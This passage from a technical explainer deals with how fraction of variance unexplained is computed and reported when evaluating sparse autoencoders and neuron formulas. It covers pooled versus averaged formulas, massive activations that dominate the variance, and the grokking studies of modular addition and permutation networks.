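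The simplest remedy is to leave out neurons that hardly vary and report how many were left out. Luo and colleagues do this for a different ratio, which measures how long a feature's signal lasts after the feature activates. They keep only features that activate at least 256 times, and drop any whose denominator is close to zero rather than adding a constant to stabilise the ratio. Another option is to report the median over neurons, which a few enormous values barely affect.

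### How much each input counts

Pooled FVU is also an average of the per-input ratios, weighted by each input's squared distance from the mean, whereas input-averaged FVU weights all inputs equally.

Suppose half the inputs lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and half at a squared distance of 99, and the squared error is 1 for every input. Pooled FVU is 1/50 = 0.02. Input-averaged FVU is the mean of 1 and 1/99, which is 0.505. The inputs near the mean contribute only 1% of the variance but nearly all of the input-averaged score.

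StefanHex could not think of a natural quantity that the input-averaged version corresponds to. A commenter on the note argued that it must be a bug, because it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be close to zero. For example, if 999 inputs have a ratio of 0.1 and one input has a squared error of 1 and a squared distance of 0.01, that input's ratio is 100, which raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2.

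Yet the two versions often rank SAEs in the same order. StefanHex plotted both scores for a range of SAEs and found them roughly proportional within a layer, although the ratio between them differed between layer 3 and layer 4. Another reply suggested why: the SAEs may do no better or worse on inputs near the mean. If the squared error is unrelated to the distance from the mean, then

input-averaged FVU / pooled FVU = (mean squared distance) × (mean of 1 / squared distance)

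The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so every SAE at the same layer has the same ratio between its two scores, and a layer whose activations have a different spread has a different ratio. The ratio is 50 × 0.505, or about 25, in the example above, and it can never be below 1. If the squared error instead grows in proportion to the squared distance, the two scores are equal.

Either the pooled or the input-averaged formula will usually work for choosing between SAEs at one layer, but comparing a pooled score with an input-averaged one causes problems.

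### The k-means comparison

StefanHex wrote the note after making this mistake. SAEs explain most of the variance in activations, and StefanHex wanted to know whether that is evidence that activations are sums of sparse features. The evidence would be weak if a much cruder method explained as much of the variance.

The crude method was k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups and replaces each vector with its group's average. It resembles an SAE that has thousands of features but can use only one at a time. StefanHex ran it on activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70m, with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the number of features in the SAEs. He took the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia.

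In StefanHex's first results, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active features per input matched it. Another researcher couldn't reproduce this and got about 60%, which rose to 72% with StefanHex's scoring code. StefanHex had used the pooled formula for the clusters, while the SAE scores were averages over inputs. StefanHex had also forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the variance, but described this as a minor error.

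When every point used the same conventional definition, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance, comparable to the plain SAEs but less than the better ones, which often explain more than 90%. In a replication on GPT-2, clustering also explained less than an SAE with 32 active features, about 87% compared with 95%.

StefanHex concluded that the corrected result is not evidence for or against SAEs. One cluster per input can still explain a surprising amount of the variance, but the claim that clustering rivals SAEs using a hundred features came from comparing two different quantities with the same name.

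### SAELens and SAEBench

The same confusion could easily affect other work, because many researchers take their scores from SAEBench and SAELens. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench the "de-facto standard SAE evaluation suite". The code that StefanHex examined divided first and then averaged over inputs. StefanHex was in touch with the SAEBench team about replacing the formula or offering both versions, and expected to do the same for SAELens.

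The package name is therefore not enough to identify the formula. SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* offers a frozen branch that reproduces the original paper's results and a main version that can change, so two people who both report "explained variance from SAEBench" may be running different code. They should state the version, and readers can then run the four-vector example above on it to find out which formula it uses.

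Software usually processes activations in batches of a few thousand. Computing FVU for each batch and averaging the results can cause a similar problem, because every batch gets equal weight however much its activations vary. To get pooled FVU, the code has to sum the squared errors and the squared distances from the mean of the whole dataset over all batches, then divide the first total by the second.

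### Normalised activations

Researchers often rescale activations before training an SAE. Whether this changes FVU depends on what they divide by.

Dividing all activations and their approximations by the same number doesn't change FVU, as with a single neuron. Dividing each neuron by its own standard deviation gives every neuron a variance of 1, so pooled FVU on the rescaled activations equals neuron-averaged FVU on the originals. Dividing each input's centred activation vector by its own length gives all the vectors the same length. If the mean of the rescaled vectors is still close to zero, pooled and input-averaged FVU are nearly equal.

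Centring the inputs, or subtracting the mean vector from each one, doesn't change pooled FVU if the reconstructions shift by the same amount, but it greatly changes the variance across components. In the four-input example, always predicting the mean vector (0, 5) should give a score of 1. The formula that uses variance across components gives 0.62 because it counts the difference between the neurons' means as variance to explain.

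Grandien and colleagues avoid most of this problem by first centring and normalising their embeddings. The components of a centred vector with hundreds of dimensions usually average close to zero, so the variance across them is almost proportional to the squared distance from the mean. Their scores should therefore be close to input-averaged FVU, and their results are consistent with this. The SAE with the lowest FVU on CLIP embeddings scored 0.061, with an average cosine similarity of 0.969. If the reconstruction of a centred vector has the best possible length, the ratio for that input is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity, which is also 0.061 when the similarity is 0.969.

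### Several layers at once

Some models reconstruct activations from several layers together. One could join the layers' vectors into one long vector and compute a single pooled FVU, but activations in some layers are much larger than in others. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the mean and variance of the lengths of GPT-2 small's residual vectors both differ across layers. If one layer has a total variance of 10,000 and an FVU of 0.1, and another has a total variance of 100 and an FVU of 0.5, the pooled FVU is 0.104, so the second layer barely affects it.

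The advice in the discussion of StefanHex's note is to compute FVU for each layer separately, then average the scores if they are similar and report them individually if not. Lei and Yao report both the individual scores and their average. They trained one SAE on four blocks of the image generator SDXL, after dividing each block's activations by a scale based on their average length. The FVUs were 0.403, 0.455, 0.364 and 0.379, averaging 0.400. The rescaling affected what the SAE learned but not how much each block counts in the average, because each block is scored separately.

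### Which version to report

Pooled FVU is the best default for measuring the quality of a reconstruction as a whole. It matches the ordinary definition when there is only one neuron, does not depend on the choice of axes, and remains stable when some inputs lie near the mean or some neurons never fire. Pooled residual variance has the same advantages but can miss a constant offset in the reconstruction.

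The neuron-averaged score is more informative than a pooled score for claims about a layer's individual neurons, preferably when reported with the median and the number of excluded neurons. Readers can't calculate any of these figures from a pooled score.

An input's own ratio is useful for deciding whether to trust a reconstruction on that input. Chatzoudis and colleagues use an SAE to adjust CLIP's image embeddings, amplifying whatever makes an image differ from the average. The ratio suits this use because it measures error relative to that difference, and they skip the adjustment when the ratio exceeds a threshold. With an SAE trained on other datasets, adjusting every image reduced accuracy on SUN, a set of scene photographs, from 51.8% to 45.8%. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of ratios on reference images, accuracy returned to 51.8%, but only because the method then adjusted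 fewer than 1% of the images. The ratio is also an imperfect guide. On EuroSAT's satellite images, a stricter threshold skipped nearly half the images and gave slightly lower accuracy than adjusting all of them.

Input-averaged FVU is worth reporting alongside the pooled score, mainly for comparison with published scores that use it. Using the variance across components has no clear advantage over either. A paper should print the formula for whichever version it reports, since "explained variance" alone could mean any of the five formulas.

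## Choosing the evaluation data and finding what dominates the variance

The same approximation of a neuron can have an FVU of 0.40 on one dataset and 0.016 on another, even if its errors are the same size on both. The denominator of FVU is the variance of the true activations, which depends on the inputs a researcher picks and not on the approximation.

### Neurons that rarely fire

A neuron that outputs 5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 25 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.2475, so an approximation with a mean squared error of 0.1 has an FVU of 0.40. If a researcher collects a sample in which the neuron fires half the time, the variance is 25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25, and the same mean squared error gives an FVU of 0.016.

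In practice the error would change as well, because an approximation makes different mistakes on firings and on silent inputs. Take a rule that always predicts either 5 or 0. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires, m the fraction of firings that the rule misses, and f the fraction of silent inputs on which it wrongly predicts a firing. Every mistake has a squared error of 25, so the mean squared error is 25(pm + (1 − p)f). Dividing by the variance, 25p(1 − p), gives

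FVU = f/p + m/(1 − p)

When firings are rare, false alarms are therefore very costly. When they are common, false alarms cost much less and misses cost more.

| Rule | FVU if the neuron fires on 1% of inputs | FVU if it fires on 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misses, false alarms on 1% of silent inputs | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Misses half the firings, no false alarms | 0.51 | 1.00 |

The first rule does no better than predicting the mean on natural data, but it looks nearly perfect on the enriched sample. Samples enriched with high activations are often used to score written explanations, and a low FVU on such a sample is weak evidence that an explanation rarely produces false alarms in ordinary text.

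A researcher can correct for the enrichment by weighting the inputs. Here firings make up 1% of the natural data but 50% of the sample, so each firing gets a weight of 0.02 and each silent input gets 1.98. Using these weights in the squared error, the mean and the variance gives an estimate of the natural FVU. The estimate is unreliable if the sample has too few silent inputs. With only 100, a rule that gives false alarms on 1% of silent inputs has a 37% chance of giving none, and its FVU would then appear to be 0 instead of 1.

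The same problem arises with models that estimate people's age from brain scans. *Mind the gap* explains that correlation and R² both fall when the people in the test set are close in age, even if the model is no worse. Similarly, a neuron's activations might vary more on computer code than on English text. To find out whether an approximation makes larger errors on code or on English, a researcher should divide both errors by the same variance or just compare the squared errors.

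### Building the test set

Researchers should score an approximation on data they did not use to fit it or to choose its settings. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, which is about models of brain responses, warns that complex models can fit noise in their training data, which inflates their scores on that data. Activations have almost no noise, but overfitting is still easy. For example, a table with one predicted activation per token has zero error on every token that occurs only once in the data used to build it.

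Holding out whole documents is best, because a document tends to repeat its own names and phrases. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for instance, uses training and validation tokens from separate ranges of documents.

The test data should also have the mix of inputs that naturally occurs in the setting the researcher's claim is about. For a claim about a language model in general, this usually means text like the model's own training data. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used such text to test its SAEs and transcoders, which were trained on Google's Gemma 3 models. For a claim about how a chatbot behaves, conversations would be a better choice.

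The amount of data needed depends on how often the neuron fires. If it fires once in 10,000 tokens, a test set of 65,536 tokens contains about seven firings on average, but could easily contain four or nine. The variance is roughly proportional to the number of firings, so the FVU could easily be off by 40%. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which would give about 210 firings and reduce the typical error to around 7%. A score for a whole activation vector needs less data because no single rare neuron determines it.

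Firings also come in clusters. A neuron that responds to chess notation might fire 200 times in one article and not at all in the next thousand articles. If an approximation gets one of those 200 firings wrong, it probably gets most of them wrong, so treating them as independent would make the score look much more certain than it is.

Resampling whole documents avoids this. The researcher draws documents at random with replacement until the new sample has as many documents as the original, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute both the squared error and the variance, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting FVUs is a 95% confidence interval. To compare two approximations, the researcher should score both on the same draws and calculate an interval for the difference.

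This interval treats the approximation as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary if the SAE were retrained. Chanin trained four variants of an SAE from three random starting points each and tested 34 measures of quality. Only seven, including all four measures of reconstruction, could reliably be used to distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. Reconstruction error is therefore one of the more reliable scores, but showing that one training method is better than another still requires several runs of each.

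### Massive activations

Researchers must also decide how to handle the first token of each text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations in language models can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates of the residual stream, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. They act as constant terms in the model's computation, and attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that have them.

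Massive activations come mostly from the MLPs, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains why the first token so often has one. A token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt, which moves it towards the direction that triggers a massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, more than 99% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a massive activation when they come first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce one later in a text if they attend mostly to themselves.

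A few such tokens can determine the whole score. Suppose a neuron outputs 100 on the first token of every 128-token text, and that its activation on all other tokens has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance across all tokens is about 78.5. A rule that predicts 100 for the first token and 0 for the rest has an FVU of 0.013, even though it explains none of the variation among the other 127 tokens.

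### The variance outside the first principal component

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that the same thing happens to SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through ten language models, allowing 64 active features per token. A massive activation moves a few tokens very far in nearly the same direction, which becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

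To see what this does to the score, split each centred activation vector into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and split each error vector in the same way. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) × FVU(rest)

where FVU(PC1) and FVU(rest) are the scores for the two parts separately. (This holds for the pooled formula, which Delisle and Tan use.) Training an SAE to minimise squared error makes it reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because most of the potential error is there. If FVU(PC1) is about 0, then

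FVU(rest) / total FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

So when PC1 has 90% of the variance, the total score understates the error in everything else by a factor of 10, and when PC1 has 99%, by a factor of 100. Delisle and Tan measured both scores on held-out text for nine of the models, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. Their results for six of them were:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
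| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.020 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 892 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. They rank best of the nine by total FVU and worst by FVU outside PC1. An approximation that reproduced PC1 exactly and predicted the mean for everything else would already explain about 99.9% of Qwen's variance, with an FVU of 0.0011. The SAEs' total FVU is a third of that because they miss a third of the variance outside PC1.

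Comparing total FVU between models, or between layers of one model, is therefore very misleading when PC1's share of the variance differs. Comparing SAEs on the same activations is safer because the factor 1/(1 − w) depends only on the data, but it can still mislead if one SAE reconstructs PC1 less accurately. For example, Delisle and Tan trained some of the Qwen SAEs on whitened activations, rescaled so that all directions vary by similar amounts. This lowered the FVU outside PC1 by 39% but made the total FVU 2.4 times as high.

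Even the length of the test passages matters. Delisle and Tan took a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M and scored it on the same kind of text cut into pieces of different lengths:

| Tokens per piece | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

Total FVU is five times higher with the longest pieces than with the shortest, even though the SAE is slightly better outside PC1 with the longest pieces. This is probably because each piece contains about the same number of massive activations regardless of its length, so they make up a smaller fraction of the tokens in long pieces. The figures fit this explanation fairly well, since the ratio of the variance along PC1 to the remaining variance falls by a factor of about four each time the length quadruples,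 from 7.1 for the shortest pieces to 2.0 for the middle ones and 0.49 for the longest.

### Dropping the first position

Leaving the first token out of the evaluation reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance afterwards, because tokens at later positions have massive activations too.

Dropping the first position works for Llama only because the software normally adds a start-of-text token, where the massive activations are concentrated. When Delisle and Tan left out this token, dropping the first position reduced PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a similar effect in Mistral-7B. Without a start token, the massive activation is on the first full stop. With one, it is on the start token instead.

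Special tokens after the first position can also account for much of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position reduced PC1's share from 77% to 67%, while dropping all special tokens as well reduced it to 15%. A paper should therefore state which tokens it excluded and whether it added a start token. It should also recompute PC1's share after the exclusion to check that it worked.

Excluding tokens can also hide failures. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 on data without the largest activations. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs had an FVU outside PC1 of 0.134, slightly better than the 0.136 of standard SAEs. On all tokens, their total FVU was 3.5, and replacing the model's activations with their output gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs.

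### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Delisle and Tan's own correction, which they call bypass, keeps all the tokens. They compute the PC1 direction from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. They add the true PC1 component back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

Bypass reduced the FVU outside PC1 in every model compared. The reduction was 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.330 to 0.218, but only 0.8 to 4.9% in the others. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output also raised the loss less with bypass. The increase for Qwen was 0.065 instead of 0.115, or 44% smaller, and for the other models it was 0.6 to 11% smaller.

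Part of the gain comes from freeing up features. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions that partly overlap with PC1. Bypass has a small advantage because it gets the PC1 component as a 65th number. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 features to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement and three other models kept 68 to 80%.

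The largest effect was on which features looked important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much setting each one to zero increased the model's loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Many different sets of features can add up to the same PC1 component, and each training run produces a different set. In the models with this problem, bypass raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

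Other measures improved less. When Delisle and Tan used the features to classify texts, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Written explanations of the most important features became more accurate for GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Bypass copies the PC1 component from the true activations without explaining it. The error along PC1 is therefore close to zero whatever the SAE has learned, so researchers who use bypass should judge the SAE by the FVU outside PC1.

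### Publicly released SAEs

The problem is milder in many of the SAEs that other researchers use. For Gemma Scope 2, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was typically about 2.1 times the total FVU. One SAE at layer 7, for example, had a total FVU of 0.061 and an FVU outside PC1 of 0.130. They tested only the SAEs for the smaller Gemma-3-1B model, and they left out special tokens, as McDougall and colleagues did in their evaluation. In the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the two scores typically differed by only 2 to 5%.

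Preprocessing explains some of this. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation vector to the same length, so a massive activation no longer counts for more than any other. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs on the original activations, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

The Qwen Scope SAEs were trained on data with extreme activations removed. On all tokens, one SAE at layer 18 had a total FVU of 0.225 but an FVU outside PC1 of 20.8, far worse than predicting the mean. Without the largest 0.8% of activations, both scores were about 0.33. Including the tokens with these activations improved the total score, even though the SAE reconstructs them very badly, because they added so much variance.

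### When the total score is the right one

PC1 is often vital to the model, so it shouldn't be ignored. Replacing the PC1 component with its average on every token raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.60 to 4.61. Doing the same to a random direction barely changed either loss. An approximation that reproduced everything except PC1 would have a perfect score outside PC1 but would still sharply raise both models' loss. If the approximation has to replace the activations, total FVU over all tokens is the right measure of its accuracy, although the size of an error doesn't determine how much it affects the model.

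In some models, PC1 matters but is easy to predict. When Delisle and Tan replaced Llama's PC1 component with its average for the token's position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.60. GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.929 to 3.933. Position alone is therefore nearly enough to replace PC1 in these two models, so reproducing it is weak evidence of an SAE's quality. In Qwen, the same replacement raised the loss to 4.44, so position alone isn't enough there.

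The FVU outside PC1 is more informative for a claim that an SAE's features account for what a model represents about a text. Reporting it with the total FVU and PC1's share of the variance takes almost no extra work, since all three come from the same activations and reconstructions. If the second principal component also has a large share, the researcher can separate it in the same way.

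## Scoring a mathematical formula for a neuron

Choosing evaluation data is much easier when a network has so few possible inputs that a researcher can run all of them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The network memorised the 30% it was trained on, and much later began answering nearly all the others correctly, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network computed its answers, in enough detail to write a formula for most of its 512 neurons.

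### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. Mapping each number a to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, turns adding numbers into adding angles.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network starts by converting the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Its attention and MLP layers then multiply these waves together, using the identity

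cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. For every candidate answer c, the output layer combines the results into cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the correct candidate gets 1 and a candidate that is off by 8 gets 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong candidate gets −0.990, so adding the two waves makes the difference obvious. The network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

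### Thirteen terms for one neuron

If this account is right, each neuron's activation should be close to a degree-2 polynomial in the four waves at one frequency. Such a polynomial has a constant, four single waves and ten products, but cos² + sin² = 1 for both a and b, which makes two of the 15 terms redundant. One way to write the 13 that remain is:

- 1
- cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)
- cos(2wa), sin(2wa), cos(2wb), sin(2wb)
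- cos(wa)cos(wb), cos(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb)

Fitting the neuron means choosing a coefficient for each term to minimise the squared error. On the full grid of 12,769 inputs, the terms are uncorrelated, so the best coefficient for a term is the average of the activation times the term, divided by the average of the term squared, whatever the other terms are. The explained variance is also the sum of each term's contribution, which is c²/2 for a single wave with coefficient c and c²/4 for a product of two waves.

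Nanda and colleagues found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a polynomial at one frequency explained over 85% of the variance, which is an FVU below 0.15.

A least-squares fit like this has no offset or scale error on the data used to fit it, because the fitted coefficients already include any shift or rescaling that would reduce the error. So FVU on that data is exactly 1 − r². Normally this would be a reason to test the formula on new data, but the fit used the full grid, so no new data is left.

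Picking the best of five frequencies for each neuron raises the score very little by luck. On pure noise, the 12 terms other than the constant would explain about 12/12,768 of the variance, or 0.1%. Terms at different key frequencies are also uncorrelated, so all 60 would explain about 0.5%, and the best single frequency can't explain more than that. For the same reason, a neuron with 85% of its variance at one frequency has at most 15% left for the other four. The score is therefore good evidence that each of these neurons works mainly at a single frequency.

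A good fit is much weaker evidence that the neuron does any multiplying. The neurons in this network replace negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU. A neuron that outputs max(0, cos(wa)) does not depend on b and contributes nothing to cos(w(a + b)), but the 13 terms still explain about 99% of its variance.

A neuron that does help, max(0, cos(wa) + cos(wb)), has an almost identical score of 98.6%. About 74% of its variance comes from the single waves cos(wa) and cos(wb), and only 11% from cos(w(a + b)), the part the algorithm needs.

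### What the output layer reads

Nanda and colleagues therefore also looked at how the output layer uses the neurons. This layer turns the 512 activations into 113 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. Ten weighted sums of neurons, two per frequency, describe this step almost completely. A single term, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each sum. The single waves that dominate individual neurons mostly cancel when the output layer adds the neurons. Four more networks trained from other random starts used different frequencies, but the same kind of term explained 92.7% to 99.3% of the variance.

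The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 inputs, about 1.4 million in total. A formula with five coefficients, one for each wave cos(w(a + b − c)), explained 95% of the logits' variance. Replacing the real logits with the formula's reduced the network's loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% had been making its answers slightly worse.

They replaced parts of the MLP as well:

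| Change | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten sums that the output layer reads | 5.27 |

Replacing the neurons with the polynomials raises the loss by only 3%, so the polynomials are good substitutes. Keeping only the a + b terms cuts the loss by 77%, even though this can discard most of a neuron's variance. For the idealised neuron above, those terms alone would have an FVU of 0.89, which makes them a very poor approximation by that measure even though they contain everything useful that the neuron does.

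### Matrices for permutations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the method to permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, a and b, and has to output the permutation ab that has the same effect as doing one after the other. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention.

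A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations. The simplest one that matters here, the sign representation, assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix for each candidate answer c. The comparison is a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when c = ab. Addition modulo 113 is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

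Their formula for a neuron is a weighted sum of the entries in the matrices for a, b and ab. For the standard representation that makes 48 terms. It explained 88.0% of the variance of 119 neurons, while the sign version explained 99.9% for another seven. (The last two neurons never fired.) The variance divides up as follows:

| Neurons | From a | From b | From ab | Unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
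| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The sign result is easy to verify by hand. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then

max(0, s − t) = ½(1 + s − t − st)

for all four combinations, and st is the sign of ab. The formula is exact, and its three varying terms are equally large, so each explains a third of the variance.

For the standard neurons, only 11.3% of the variance comes from the product that the algorithm uses. In similar networks trained on addition modulo 113, the average was 12%, close to the 11% for the idealised neuron. Chughtai and colleagues found that removing the parts that depend on a or b alone didn't change the loss, but removing the standard product part raised it from 0.0000024 to 7.55. A formula without any product terms would have explained about 77% of the variance of these neurons while leaving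 out the part the algorithm needs.

### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated this setup with 128 networks for five items and 100 for six. Apart from the sign neurons, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, and they instead proposed an algorithm based on cosets.

Sorting the 120 permutations of five items by where each one sends item 1 gives five piles of 24. The pile that leaves item 1 in place is a subgroup, because combining any two of its members gives another member. The five piles are the cosets of this subgroup, and each of the other four comes from combining all the subgroup's members with one suitable permutation. Sorting by which item ends up in place 5 also gives five piles of 24, which are cosets of a related subgroup. The 120 permutations have 156 subgroups in all, and each subgroup divides them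 into piles of equal size.

Suppose the first permutation moves item 1 to place x, and the second moves whatever is in place y to place 5. Together they move item 1 to place 5 exactly when x = y. A coset neuron adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y, and the two cancel when x = y. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other. A nonzero sum means item 1 does not end up in place 5. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

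To find out which subgroup a neuron uses, they measured how nearly constant its input from one permutation is within each coset:

C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (total variance)

This is a form of FVU. As with the rule that used only the current word, the lowest FVU for a rule that knows only the coset is the average variance within the cosets divided by the total variance. The cosets are all the same size, so they deserve equal weight, but C adds up their variances instead of averaging them. Therefore

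FVU = C / (number of cosets)

One neuron that Stander and colleagues studied came to use a subgroup with 20 members, which has six cosets. After 100,000 training steps its C was 2.96, an FVU of 0.49. By 130,000 steps C was below 0.00001. They interpret a C of 1 or more to mean that sorting into cosets doesn't reduce the variance, but that would be true only if C were an average over the cosets. With six cosets, a C of 1 is an FVU of 0.17. This error does little to weaken their case, since C was below one millionth for the vast majority of neurons.

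The sum has an advantage over FVU for choosing among subgroups. A subgroup with two members has 60 cosets, so a rule with one prediction per coset has 60 free values for 120 permutations and would explain about half the variance of pure noise. Its FVU would be a misleadingly low 0.5, but its C would be about 30.

### Why both formulas fit

The coset and representation formulas are both almost perfect when scored at the same stage of the network. Stander and colleagues' C of one millionth is for the neuron's input from one permutation, before the ReLU. The 12% unexplained variance is for activations after the ReLU on pairs of permutations, so comparing it with C does not show that cosets fit better. The fairer comparison is with how well representations explain the encoding of a single permutation, for which Chughtai and colleagues found 93.0% of the variance in the standard representation,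 6.95% in the sign representation and 0.00% left over.

If the coset account is right, the representation formula has to fit the neurons. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if it sends item j to place i, and zeros elsewhere. A function that depends only on where item 1 goes is a weighted sum of the entries in column 1. A change of coordinates splits the 5 × 5 matrix into the standard 4 × 4 matrix and a constant. Any function that is constant on these cosets is therefore a weighted sum of standard matrix entries plus a constant, so the representation formula fits it perfectly whether or not the network ever multiplies matrices.

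The two accounts also predict the same logits up to a constant, so no measure of fit to those logits could distinguish them. Stander and colleagues describe the network as counting the cosets that a candidate c shares with the right answer, ab. For the subgroups that keep one item in place, this count is the number of items that c and ab send to the same place. It also equals the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix for ab followed by the inverse of c, which is the standard trace plus 1.

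But the two accounts aren't equivalent. Many functions in the standard representation, including the trace, are not constant on cosets, so the representation account gives no reason to expect the pattern that Stander and colleagues found in nearly every neuron.

### Causal tests that did not settle it

Stander and colleagues also made some changes to the networks that should damage a coset algorithm and some that should not. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which was the result they found hardest to explain with matrices. It fits a coset algorithm, which depends only on whether a sum is zero, because ReLU also outputs zero for half of the nonzero sums, the negative ones.

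Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this kind of addition has no subgroups except the trivial ones, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results went the same way:

| Change | Accuracy, permutations (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
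| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Replacing ReLU with |x| therefore roughly doubles what remains, which helps by making a network that is already right more confident, for reasons unrelated to cosets. Passing these tests only weakly supports the coset account, because networks with a different algorithm pass them too, though failing them would have been a serious problem for it.

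### Turning an explanation into a proof

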